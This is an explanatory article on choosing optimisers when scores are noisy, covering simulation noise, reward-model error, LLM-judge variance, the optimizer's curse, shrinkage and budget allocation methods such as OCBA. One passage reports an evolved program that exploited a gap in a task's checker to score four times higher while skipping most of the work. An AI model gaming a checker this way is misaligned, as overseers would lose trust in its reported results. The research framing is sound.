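# Choosing optimisers for objectives evaluated with noise, such as reward models

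## What is a noisy objective, and in what ways is a reward model noisy?

Optimisation means searching for the candidate that does best on some objective. Most textbook methods assume that the objective can be computed exactly, but often it can't. An engineer testing a factory layout in a simulation gets a somewhat different output from every run, and a developer testing new instructions for a chatbot sees its success rate change each time it answers the same questions. Researchers call these noisy optimisation problems, or simulation optimisation when the scores come from a simulator. In a newer case from machine learning, developers improve a language model using scores from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human ratings or comparisons to score the first one's outputs. These scores are also wrong, but mostly in a different way from a simulator's, and the difference determines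 which remedies work.

### The noise model

A candidate x might be a stock level, a set of machine settings or a text. Write f(x) for its true objective, the quantity one wants to improve, and y(x) for the score that a single evaluation returns. Then

y(x) = f(x) + e(x),

where e(x) is a random error with mean zero. Halim, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation*, use this form with a normally distributed error. *Understanding the Variance Dichotomy in Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) gives the version for simulators: each run draws fresh random inputs, and the true objective is the mean output over all such draws.

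*Bayesian Optimisation vs. Input Uncertainty Reduction* (Ungredda, Pearce and Branke, 2020) uses a newspaper vendor's choice of stock as a test case. Suppose the vendor buys x papers each morning at 3 apiece, sells them at 5 and throws the rest away, and that demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 150. One simulated day is one evaluation. Mean profit is highest with 90 papers, at 140, compared with 137.5 for 80 papers. But the profit of a single day at 90 papers has a standard deviation of about 61, so simulating one day at each stock level gives almost no evidence about which is better.

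The vendor can simulate the same stock level many times and take the mean, which is called explicit averaging. With n runs, the standard error falls by a factor of √n. Reducing it to 2.5, the gap between the two stock levels, takes about 600 simulated days for the 90-paper option alone. Those runs count against the evaluation budget, the total number of scores, simulation runs or tokens that the search may use, leaving fewer for untried stock levels. With too little averaging, the highest score among many candidates tends to belong to a lucky one (the winner's curse).

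The size of the noise in this example also changes with the candidate. A vendor who stocks 50 papers sells out every day and earns exactly 100, so there is no noise; at 150 papers the standard deviation is about 144. Statisticians call noise of varying size heteroscedastic and noise of constant size homoscedastic. The effect is stronger in queues. For the simplest model of a single server, *Comparison of Gaussian process modeling software* (2017) gives the number of customers a mean of x/(1−x) and a variance of x/(1−x)², where x is the arrival rate as a share of the service rate. Raising x from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the mean by nine and the variance by forty-five. Halim and colleagues note that most noisy-optimisation algorithms were nevertheless developed on test problems with constant noise.

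### Error that repetition does not remove

So far the vendor's simulator has drawn demand from the right distribution, but a real vendor would have to estimate that distribution from old sales records. Suppose the estimate is off, and the simulator draws demand between 70 and 170. The best stock in the simulator is then 110 papers, with a mean profit of 180. With real customers, stocking 110 papers would earn a mean profit of 130, less than the 140 from stocking 90. A million more runs would make the estimate of 180 more precise but wouldn't correct the error in the demand distribution.

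The noise model therefore needs a second error term:

y(x) = f(x) + b(x) + e(x).

Here e(x) is fresh noise, drawn anew at each evaluation, and b(x) is fixed error, which is the same every time a given candidate is scored. If the fresh noise has variance σ²(x), the mean of n repeats has an expected squared error of b(x)² + σ²(x)/n, so repetition reduces only the second term. Fixed error can change the ranking of candidates only if b(x) differs between them. In the vendor's faulty simulator, b(x) is 0 at 50 papers, 30 at 90 and 50 at 110, which biases the search towards overstocking.

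Better information about the world does reduce b(x). Ungredda and colleagues let the vendor spend the budget either on simulation runs or on finding more records of past sales, and their algorithm picks whichever has the larger expected gain per unit of cost. *Stochastic Kriging for Inadequate Simulation Models* (2018) likewise uses separate terms for a simulation's random error and for the discrepancy between the simulation model and the real system.

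### Four kinds of uncertainty

*Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* (Jin and Branke, 2005), a survey that much of the later literature builds on, divides the uncertainties an optimiser may face into four kinds. One is noisy fitness, such as the day-to-day variation in the vendor's profit ("fitness" is the evolutionary term for a candidate's score). The optimiser ought to work on the expected score, which it can approximate by averaging repeated evaluations.

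Robustness means that a design still works if it changes after the search, for example when a workshop cuts a part slightly off its specified size. As with noise, one averages over random disturbances, but here they are added to the design x, not to the score. The averaged score therefore depends on the shape of f around x, so the most robust design need not be the one with the highest f. The designer can also choose which disturbances to test, which is not possible with noise.

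With approximated fitness, the true score takes too much work to compute often, or has no formula, so the searcher fits a model to limited data and optimises its output. Jin and Branke describe the resulting error as systematic, meaning that its mean is not zero, and as deterministic once the model exists, so scoring a candidate again cannot reduce it. They advise using the true fitness function for some evaluations, and see the difficulty in balancing the model's quick but inaccurate scores against the work of computing correct ones.

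Their remaining category is the time-varying objective. The score is exact at any moment, but the best candidate changes over time, so the search has to keep tracking it.

### The main families of optimiser

When there are few candidates, perhaps under a hundred, one can simulate them all and use the budget to distinguish the best from the rest. *A Review of Sequential Decision Making via Simulation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists this as ranking and selection. Larger spaces require a search method. Local methods move from one candidate to a neighbour. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse neighbour, but less often as a "temperature" parameter falls, and tabu search keeps a list of recent candidates that it may not revisit. Population methods handle many candidates at once. A genetic algorithm selects, recombines and mutates them, a particle swarm moves each one under the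 influence of others, and CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, samples them from a normal distribution whose centre and shape it adjusts towards those that score better.

For continuous variables, other methods estimate a slope and step along it. Measuring the slope separately in every dimension takes at least one extra run per dimension, whereas simultaneous perturbation (SPSA) changes all the variables together and needs only two runs per estimate. Bayesian optimisation instead fits a statistical surface, usually a Gaussian process (also known as kriging), to the scores so far and uses the surface and its uncertainty to choose the next point.

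### What a reward model is

Jin and Branke mention art design and music composition among the uses of approximated fitness: only a person can judge the results, people tire, and a model that embodies their opinions can stand in for them. A reward model does the same job for text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses, A and B, to the same prompt and choose one. The usual training method, which Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, set out, assumes the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

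P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])),

where r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average of −ln P over the choices that the annotators made. Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance of preference, a lead of one point to 73% and a lead of two to 88%. Adding a constant to both scores changes nothing, so only differences between responses to the same prompt carry meaning.

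The simplest way to use such a model is best-of-N. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The language model stays unchanged. In the terms used above, the responses are the candidates and N is the budget.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, and developers use the KL divergence to measure how far it has moved from the starting model. For a tuned model π and a starting model π₀, the KL divergence is the average of ln[π(response)/π₀(response)] over responses drawn from the tuned model. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability. If the starting model gives a particular answer one time in a hundred and the tuned model always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. Standard RLHF maximises the expected reward while keeping the KL divergence under a limit.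 The limit matters because the reward is a proxy, a computable score that stands in for the true objective. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how optimising the proxy first improves the true objective but worsens it when taken too far, which is called over-optimisation.

A trained reward model gives the same prompt and response the same score every time, apart from rounding effects, so its error falls mainly under approximated fitness. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) models the learned reward as the true reward plus a normally distributed error whose variance depends on the prompt and the response. This looks just like heteroscedastic noise, but much of the randomness it describes comes from training the reward model. A developer who trains one model draws each of its errors once and then optimises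 against the result. The paper also assumes that errors on different responses are independent, which is hard to reconcile with biases towards features, such as length, that many responses share.

Jin and Branke's remedy of returning to the true fitness function is also less reliable for reward models. It means asking people again, and Lambert notes that labels gathered in a controlled setting are only a proxy for what later users want. The other categories also apply in minor ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift, in which labels change over time, among the common faults of preference data, and this drift makes the objective change too.

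### Where the error in a reward signal comes from

A reward signal may depend on a language model that writes responses, a set of prompts, a learned scorer and the people who labelled the scorer's training data. Each of these introduces errors. When an evaluation is repeated, the errors from any source that is resampled are drawn afresh, while the rest stay fixed.

| Source of error | Does scoring the same candidate again reduce it? | What else reduces it |
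|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses | Yes, if each repeat draws new responses | – |
| Judge that varies between calls | Yes, towards that judge's own average | – |
| Finite set of prompts | No, while the set stays the same | New prompts |
| Mislabelled preferences | No | More or better labels, then retraining |
| Training seed of the reward model | No | In part, averaging separately trained models |
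| Systematic bias | No | Changing the data, the scorer or the protocol |

Sampling responses adds noise when the candidate is a system prompt (the standing instructions to a language model) or a whole model, because either can produce many different answers. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out the case of right-or-wrong scoring. If a system prompt succeeds on a question with probability p, the mean of M answers has variance p(1−p)/M, and over K questions with M answers each the variance falls in proportion to 1/(KM). This is the classic kind of noise, drawn afresh at each evaluation, and it disappears when the candidate is one finished text. "Reward variance" can also mean the spread of rewards across a model's different outputs, as in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). That spread gives an optimiser differences to learn from.

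Many developers use a general language model as the judge instead of a trained reward model. Its verdict on the same pair of responses can vary from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave 29 pairs of responses to two small, older OpenAI models, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, though the medians were only 4% and 6%, because verdicts on a few pairs split almost evenly. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on ordinary pairs should be more consistent. The problem is worse when the scores are used to pick the best output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) re-scored eight outputs for each of 39 tables. Three repeats gave identical scores in 68.6% of cases, but the same set of top scorers for only 16 of the tables.

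Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can reduce this noise. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), three open models checked summaries for factual consistency, and a majority vote over three runs raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Switching off random sampling made the judges repeatable but slightly less accurate than an average single run with sampling. Without sampling, a judge makes the same errors on every run, so voting can't remove them. Because a consistent judge can still be wrong, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

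Using a finite set of prompts introduces an error that is easy to mistake for ordinary sampling noise, but repeated sampling doesn't reduce it. Running the same thirty questions again gives a more precise estimate of performance on those thirty, but no new information about performance on others. Gao and colleagues found that on competition mathematics, the differences between system prompts shrank as they averaged over more questions, because instructions that helped on one question hurt on another. A ranking based on a few questions therefore depends partly on which questions were chosen. Even so, two questions that they picked for separating system prompts well yielded instructions that carried over to other reasoning benchmarks.

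The labels themselves contain mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of wrong labels at 1.4% and 3.6% in two public preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer, and at 39% and 48% in two others, HH-RLHF and SHP. The last figure is nearly what random labels would give, and it probably counts much honest disagreement as error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, which better procedures can fix, from differences in belief, which it treats as information worth keeping. Adding annotators averages out the lapses but cannot turn two opposed views into one true score. The mistakes affect the reward model during training, and a model that has memorised a wrong label repeats the error every time it is called.

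Training a reward model also adds random error. Banerjee and Gopalan trained ten reward models from the same base model, with the same data and settings, and the ten gave widely differing scores to one short answer about who created Superman. Averaging the ten would take ten times the training compute and cancel only part of this error, because the models' errors are not fully independent. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), outputs selected with one reward model were also overrated by other reward models that shared its pretraining run. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in training seed, against an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second seed was worth about a tenth of an independent judge.

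This averaging does not remove systematic bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the public rankings. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it expressed no doubt, and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged. An older model scored long answers too highly, while several newer ones, whose makers had curated the data to prevent this, penalised correct answers for being long.

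Changing how a judge is called can reduce some biases. One of Yagubyan's two judges favoured whichever response came first in 21 of 29 questions. This error stays the same if the call is repeated in the same order, but it averages out over repeated calls if the order is shuffled each time. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases of length, hedging and position by removing one direction per bias from the reward model's internal representation. The method worked poorly on sycophancy (higher scores for agreeing with the user) and on a preference for the style of particular language models.

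## Why is the best-scoring candidate usually worse than its score?

Suppose three candidates all have a true value of zero, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is correct on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 too high on average, because choosing the top score tends to select a large positive error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduces the effect with this example. The average overestimate grows with the number of candidates, from 0.56 for two to 1.54 for ten.

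Smith and Winkler wrote for analysts who rank investments by estimated value. The older name, the winner's curse, comes from auctions. When firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and so tends to lose money. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that "curse" does not mean a bad decision, since the top scorer may well be the right choice even though its score is too optimistic.

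The effect does not depend on normal errors or equal true values. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the one with the highest true value. Then

y(w) − f(w) ≥ y(b) − f(b),

because y(w) is at least as large as y(b), and f(w) is at most as large as f(b). If the scores are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, the winner's overstatement, averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that it averages exactly zero only if the top scorer is always the truly best candidate.

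Overstatement is worst when the candidates are equally good, and shrinks as their true values move apart. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, it averages 0.54, and the best candidate scores highest 73% of the time. With −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, whose original simulation had an error that gave average overstatements of 0.22 and 0.05. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) still reproduces the old numbers.

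Errors that the candidates share inflate the winner's score less. Suppose two candidates are equally good, and each score is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's score is half a point too high on average. If the two errors are always the same, the winner's score is correct on average.

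### The size of the gap

Candidates usually differ in true value as well. Suppose that the true values of N candidates vary independently around a mean of zero with standard deviation s, and that each candidate gets one score, y = f + e, whose error has standard deviation t. Both distributions are normal, so the scores are normal too, with variance s² + t². Write m(N) for the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for three draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The winner's expected score is then

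m(N)·√(s² + t²).

Its expected true value depends on how much of a score reflects true value. The covariance of f and y is s² and the variance of y is s² + t², so a candidate with score y has an expected true value of y·s²/(s² + t²). This also holds for the winner, because the other candidates' scores carry no information about its true value. Multiplying the expected top score by this fraction gives

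m(N)·s²/√(s² + t²).

With N = 100 and s = t = 1, the winner scores about 3.55 but has a true value of about 1.77, so half of its lead over the average candidate is luck. Choosing by true value would have given a candidate with a value of about 2.51. The score therefore overstates the winner's value by about 1.77, but the noise lowers the true value of the chosen candidate by only about 0.7.

The formulas hold for both fresh noise and fixed error, because each candidate is scored only once. In best-of-N, s is the spread of true quality among the responses, and t is the spread of the reward model's errors on them.

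*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested a version of this model on language models that rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time. Hu and Tang used some of 600 test questions to pick the best rewrite and the rest to estimate its true accuracy, then compared its lead over the average rewrite on both sets. When they picked on 16 questions, the true lead was 1% to 51% of the measured one. Across nine settings and several test sizes, the Gaussian formula predicted this ratio with a mean error of 0.06. It overestimated the ratio where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because the true effects had heavier tails than a normal distribution. Hu and Tang also note that the formula is a form of the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will reappear in the offspring.

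### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior estimate, using Bayes' rule, before choosing. If the true values have a prior mean of μ, the corrected score in the Gaussian model is

μ + [s²/(s² + t²)]·(y − μ).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the prior mean. In the example above, it reduces the winning score from 3.55 to 1.77.

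If the prior is right, the winner's corrected score is neither too high nor too low on average. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation. The raw scores are unbiased given the true values, but the person choosing knows only the scores. The corrected score is the expected true value given all the scores, so it remains correct whichever candidate one uses those scores to pick.

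When all candidates have the same prior and the same noise, the same increasing function corrects every score, so the ranking doesn't change and the top scorer is still the best choice. The correction changes only the expected gain, which matters when deciding whether the gain is worth the resources it requires.

When some scores are noisier than others, shrinking them can change the ranking. Another comment on the same post imagines ten boxes of gold coins with a number written on each. One number, 50, is exact. The other nine are the true count plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. These nine numbers have a variance of about 71.5, and the dice account for 66.5 of that. This leaves about 5 for the variance of the true counts, so the shrinkage factor is 5/71.5, or 0.07. Shrinking the highest number, 60, towards the nine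 boxes' mean of 48.6 gives 49.4, slightly less than the exact 50. Nine numbers are too few to estimate the factor well, but the exact box is the right choice, because the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the other nine.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that choosing by corrected scores is never worse on average than choosing by raw ones. A candidate's corrected score is its expected true value, so picking the highest one gives the best expected result.

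Shrinkage can also change the decision when the alternative is to keep the current version. Suppose that rewriting a chatbot's instructions changes its accuracy by an average of μ = −2 points, that the true effects have a standard deviation of s = 4 points, and that the measurement noise has a standard deviation of t = 8 points, which is realistic for a 16-question test. The expected true gain is then positive only if the measured gain exceeds −μ·t²/s², or 8 points. A rewrite that measured 5 points better would still be expected to lower accuracy. A negative μ is realistic too, since only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round in Hu and Tang's experiments improved on the instructions they were meant to replace.

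### Where the prior comes from

The correction requires a prior, and Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where that prior should come from. If the prior is wrong, the guarantee fails. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people who know little about the candidates will tend to assume too wide a spread of true values, so they shrink the scores too little and part of the bias remains.

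Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which treats the prior mean as uncertain too. It shrinks scores towards a weighted average of the initial guess at that mean and the mean of the observed scores. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) developed such a method for experiments at Meta, where the measured effects of the best-performing product changes are likely to be inflated. Their model allows the amount of shrinkage to differ between experiments. They report that it had less bias and more reliable uncertainty intervals than existing methods, even when the data departed substantially from its assumptions.

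The searcher can often estimate s from the scores, as with the boxes, by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores. Hu and Tang did this using the rewrites' results on individual questions. On 16 questions, the winners' average measured lead was 5.0 points too high before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of the truth afterwards. Estimates from single runs were much less precise.

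Assuming a normal distribution affects the size of the correction more than its direction. Vaeth (2025) proves that a less precise score still leaves the estimate closer to the prior mean whenever the noise is symmetric with a single peak and the prior is symmetric and log-concave (and so not heavy-tailed). Other corrections don't need a prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) constructs estimates that are equally likely to be too high or too low, and confidence intervals that remain valid given which candidate won.

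### Scoring the winner again

A simpler way to get an unbiased estimate is to choose the candidate using one set of scores and report its score from a second set. If the errors in the second set are unbiased and independent of those in the first, the selection does not bias the reported score. However, evaluations reserved for the second set do not help to find a better candidate.

Hu and Tang found that when a model had gone through many rounds of selection on the same 16 questions, its final score exceeded its accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for selection on 256 questions. Testing the first and the current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, as large as many of the gains.

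Scoring a candidate a second time corrects for noise that changes between evaluations, but not for error that stays the same, such as a reward model's. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, encountered both kinds of error when they compared systems in which a language model evolves programs. One task, scheduling transactions, used a random workload at each evaluation, so they re-scored the best program from every run. This corrected for lucky workloads but not for a gap in the task's automatic checker, which let the top program score about four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling one transaction per workload and skipping the other 99.

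### Does testing more candidates make the outcome worse?

In the Gaussian model, a larger search does no harm, even though the overstatement grows with the number of candidates. With s = t = 1, the expected values are as follows.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
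| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The winner's true value rises at every step. It is s/√(s² + t²) of the best value available, or 71% here, regardless of the number of candidates. Repeating evaluations raises this ratio by lowering t, but uses budget that could go to new candidates. Even if the noise is three times as large as the spread of true values, the winner's expected true value rises from 0.79 with 100 candidates to 1.03 with 1,000. The curse alone therefore makes gains smaller than they look but does not turn them into losses.

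In Hu and Tang's results for GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions, the real improvement on two tasks was much smaller than GEPA's own scores indicated. On a question-classification task with 16 validation questions, the scores rose by 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2. On a set of banking queries, the scores rose by 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2, too small to distinguish from zero.

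If the true objective falls as the search grows, one of the model's assumptions must have failed. One such assumption is that all scores are equally noisy. Suppose half the candidates have a true value of 5 and a noise of 1, and the other half have a true value of 4 and a noise of 2. With one candidate of each kind, the top scorer's true value averages 4.67. With a hundred of each, the top scorer is nearly always a noisier candidate, and the average drops to about 4.05. Shrinking each score according to its noise largely prevents this, if the searcher knows how noisy each score is. Other assumptions are that errors have thin tails and are unrelated to true value, and a reward model's fixed errors may violate both.

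## Should a fixed budget buy new candidates or repeat evaluations?

Suppose a searcher can afford 100 evaluations. Scoring 100 candidates once each gives the widest choice, but luck then has a large influence on which one wins. Scoring 10 candidates ten times each makes the choice more reliable, but the best of 10 is usually not as good as the best of 100. The Gaussian model from the previous section can compare the two plans. If each of k candidates gets r scores, the error variance of its mean score falls from t² to t²/r, so the winner's expected true value is

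m(k)·s²/√(s² + t²/r), with kr = 100.

As before, s and t are the standard deviations of the true values and the noise, and m(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. With s = 1, the formula gives these values.

| Candidates × repeats | t = 0.3 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.40 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 50 × 2 | 2.20 | 1.84 | 0.96 |
| 25 × 4 | 1.94 | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| 10 × 10 | 1.53 | 1.47 | 1.12 |
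| 5 × 20 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 0.97 |

With little noise, one score per candidate is best. When the noise is as large as the spread of true values, two scores per candidate are slightly better than one. When the noise is three times that spread, the best plan is about 14 candidates with seven scores each, which gives a value of 1.13. Anything between 10 and 20 candidates does nearly as well.

Noisier scores call for more repeats because the benefit of repeating grows with the noise, while the loss from having fewer candidates stays the same. Going from 100 candidates to 50 lowers m(k) by 10%, however noisy the scores are. Scoring each candidate twice halves the noise variance, which by itself raises the winner's expected value by 2% if t = 0.3, by 15% if t = 1 and by 35% if t = 3. Going from 50 candidates to 25 lowers m(k) by another 13%, and doubling the scores per candidate again raises the expected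 value by only 10% at t = 1, but by 30% at t = 3.

Larger budgets also favour repeats, because m(k) rises more slowly as k grows. Halving the number of candidates from 10,000 to 5,000 lowers it by less than 5%. With 10,000 evaluations and t = 1, scoring 1,000 candidates ten times each gives 3.09, compared with 2.72 for scoring 10,000 once each.

The table assumes that a new candidate uses no more of the budget than a repeat evaluation. If producing a candidate uses as much as four evaluations, the best number of repeats at t = 1 rises from two to about three. The table also assumes that each evaluation has fresh noise. Repeats don't reduce fixed error, so with a fixed reward model the budget should go to new candidates.

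### Ranking and selection

Giving every candidate the same number of repeats wastes part of the budget, because a few scores are often enough to rule out the weak ones. Ranking and selection is the field of research on better ways to divide the evaluations. Machine-learning researchers call the same problem best-arm identification, where a candidate is an arm, after the lever of a slot machine, and an evaluation is a pull.

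Li and Gao (2022), in *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms*, describe the usual measures of success. The probability of correct selection is the chance that the chosen candidate is truly the best. The expected opportunity cost is the average amount by which the chosen candidate's true value falls short of the best one's, so choosing a candidate that is almost the best adds little to it. He, Chick and Chen, in *The Opportunity Cost and OCBA Selection Procedures in Ordinal Optimization*, build selection procedures around the second measure. Minimising it is the same as maximising the chosen candidate's expected true value, the quantity in the table above. Clinical trials and advertising need a different measure, cumulative regret, which adds up the shortfall over every evaluation, because each test of a poor option is itself a loss.

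Ranking candidates correctly takes fewer evaluations than measuring them precisely. Suppose two candidates' true values differ by 1 and each candidate's scores have a standard deviation of 2. With 8 scores each, the worse candidate has the higher mean 16% of the time. With 72 scores each, this happens 0.1% of the time, although the standard error of each mean falls only from 0.71 to 0.24. Li and Gao note that the chance of a wrong order falls exponentially with the number of samples n, while the error of the estimates shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

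The indifference-zone approach fixes the reliability rather than the budget. The user chooses δ, the smallest difference worth detecting, and a confidence level such as 95%. The procedure guarantees at least that probability of picking the best candidate, provided it is at least δ better than every other. With two candidates, δ = 1 and a known noise standard deviation of 2, this takes 22 evaluations of each. With ten candidates, a simple method that divides the 5% risk equally among the nine comparisons needs 52 evaluations of each, or 520 in all. Halving δ quadruples these numbers. The calculation allows for the case where all nine other candidates are exactly δ worse than the best, so it usually requires more evaluations than necessary.

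Sequential halving is a simple alternative when the budget is fixed. The searcher splits the budget into equal rounds, spreads each round evenly over the remaining candidates, and drops the worse half after each round. With 16 candidates and 128 evaluations, there are four rounds of 32. All 16 candidates get 2 scores each, then 8 get 4 more each, 4 get 8 more each, and the last 2 get 16 more each. If the searcher keeps the earlier scores, each finalist ends up with 30 scores, compared with 8 under equal allocation.

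Sequential halving requires no estimate of the noise or the gaps between candidates. Its main risk comes in the first round, when two unlucky scores can eliminate the best candidate. A related method, successive rejects, drops one candidate at a time. Racing methods for parameter tuning drop a candidate whenever the evidence against it is strong enough.

### Optimal computing budget allocation

Candidates that survive a round of sequential halving all get the same number of further scores, even if some are much closer to the leader than others. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2000), in *Simulation Budget Allocation for Further Enhancing the Efficiency of Ordinal Optimization*, instead derived a separate share of the budget for each candidate, a method known as optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA). Let b be the best candidate, σᵢ the noise standard deviation of candidate i, and dᵢ the gap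 between its true value and that of b. The number of evaluations nᵢ should then satisfy

nᵢ ∝ (σᵢ/dᵢ)² for every candidate other than b,

n_b = σ_b·√(Σ nᵢ²/σᵢ²), where the sum runs over every candidate other than b.

The first formula gives a candidate more evaluations if its scores are noisy or if it is close to the best. Doubling the noise or halving the gap quadruples the number of evaluations. This makes each gap the same number of standard errors wide, so that no rival is much more likely than another to overtake the best by luck. The best candidate has its own formula because it takes part in every comparison. With nine equally good and equally noisy rivals, it gets three times as many evaluations as each of them.

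For example, suppose candidates A, B and C have true values of 10, 9 and 6, and the noise is 2 for A and B and 4 for C. The first formula gives B a weight of (2/1)² = 4 and C a weight of (4/4)² = 1. The second gives A a weight of 2·√(4²/2² + 1²/4²), or about 4.03. Out of 100 evaluations, A gets 45, B 44 and C 11. The table compares this allocation with three simpler rules.

| Evaluations in proportion to | A, B, C | Chance of choosing wrongly | Largest standard error |
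|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33, 33, 34 | 2.1% | 0.69 |
| Noise standard deviation | 25, 25, 50 | 3.9% | 0.57 |
| Noise variance | 17, 17, 66 | 7.2% | 0.49 |
| OCBA | 45, 44, 11 | 1.0% | 1.21 |

Equal shares would need about 130 evaluations to match OCBA's error rate. OCBA saves more evaluations when there are more weak candidates. Suppose the noise is 2 for every candidate, one rival is 1 point behind the best and eight others are 4 points behind. OCBA then gives about 40% of the budget to each of the top two, compared with 10% under equal shares.

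Some papers use the name OCBA for allocating evaluations in proportion to standard deviation alone. The full formulas reduce to this with two candidates, because the gap cancels. With more candidates it is a simplification, and in the example it does worse than equal shares because half of the budget goes to a candidate that is noisy but clearly worse.

Chen and colleagues' derivation assumes that the best candidate gets far more evaluations than any other, which is not true in the example (45 against 44). Li and Gao compare the resulting formulas with a version that drops this assumption and makes the chance of error fall as fast as possible as the budget grows. In the example, that version allocates 47, 47 and 6 evaluations. Its error rate with only 100 evaluations is slightly higher, about 1.5%, because C's mean rests on six scores. This agrees with Li and Gao's observation that the original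 formulas can do as well or better on small budgets, while the other version may do better on large ones. *Optimal Simulation Budget Allocation Under Unknown Sampling Variance* (2025) notes that a Bayesian analysis also leads to the OCBA equations if the noise variances are known.

A real searcher knows neither the gaps nor the noise. *Analyzing and provably improving fixed budget ranking and selection algorithms* (2018) gives the usual procedure:

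1. Evaluate every candidate a few times, and estimate its mean and variance.
2. Put these estimates into the formulas to get each candidate's share of the evaluations so far plus a small increment.
3. Run more evaluations of the candidates that are below their share. The others keep what they have, since evaluations already run can't be refunded.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Li and Gao prove that the shares converge to the optimal ones when the variances are known. They also report advice to keep the increment below 100 evaluations or a tenth of the number of candidates, and to add evaluations one at a time when each takes a lot of time or compute. However, the convergence result describes large budgets. With a noise standard deviation of 2, the mean of five initial scores has a standard error of 0.9, almost as large as the gap between A and B. If the best candidate's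 initial scores are poor by chance, its estimated gap is too wide, and it gets few further evaluations to correct the estimate.

The formulas cover only existing candidates, so the optimiser in *Enhanced Global Optimization with Parallel Global and Local Structures* (2022) starts each iteration by looking for new ones. It then uses OCBA to divide a separate allowance of repeat evaluations among all the candidates found so far. Some versions of CMA-ES also adjust the number of repeats to the noise during the search.

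### Estimating every score

When the aim is to measure all the candidates well, evaluations can be allocated in proportion to noise variance. This makes all the standard errors equal, which keeps the largest as small as possible. In the example with A, B and C, this rule gives the lowest maximum standard error of the four (0.49) but the highest chance of choosing wrongly. OCBA gives the highest maximum standard error and the lowest chance of choosing wrongly, because it leaves C's score imprecise once C is clearly not the best.

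Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, apply the variance rule to language models that rate responses. Their algorithm first calls the judge equally often on every response to estimate the variances. It then gives each further call to the response with the highest ratio of estimated variance to calls so far. It uses an upper confidence limit for the variance, so that a response whose first ratings happened to agree still gets enough calls.

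Saha and colleagues tested adaptive allocation on 1,000 prompts with responses from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, rated each response 30 times on each of four attributes, and the researchers simulated judge calls by drawing from these ratings at random. For helpfulness as rated by GPT-4.1 nano, the largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.27 points with adaptive allocation and 0.41 with equal allocation. With equal allocation, the largest error was 0.29 after 100,000 calls.

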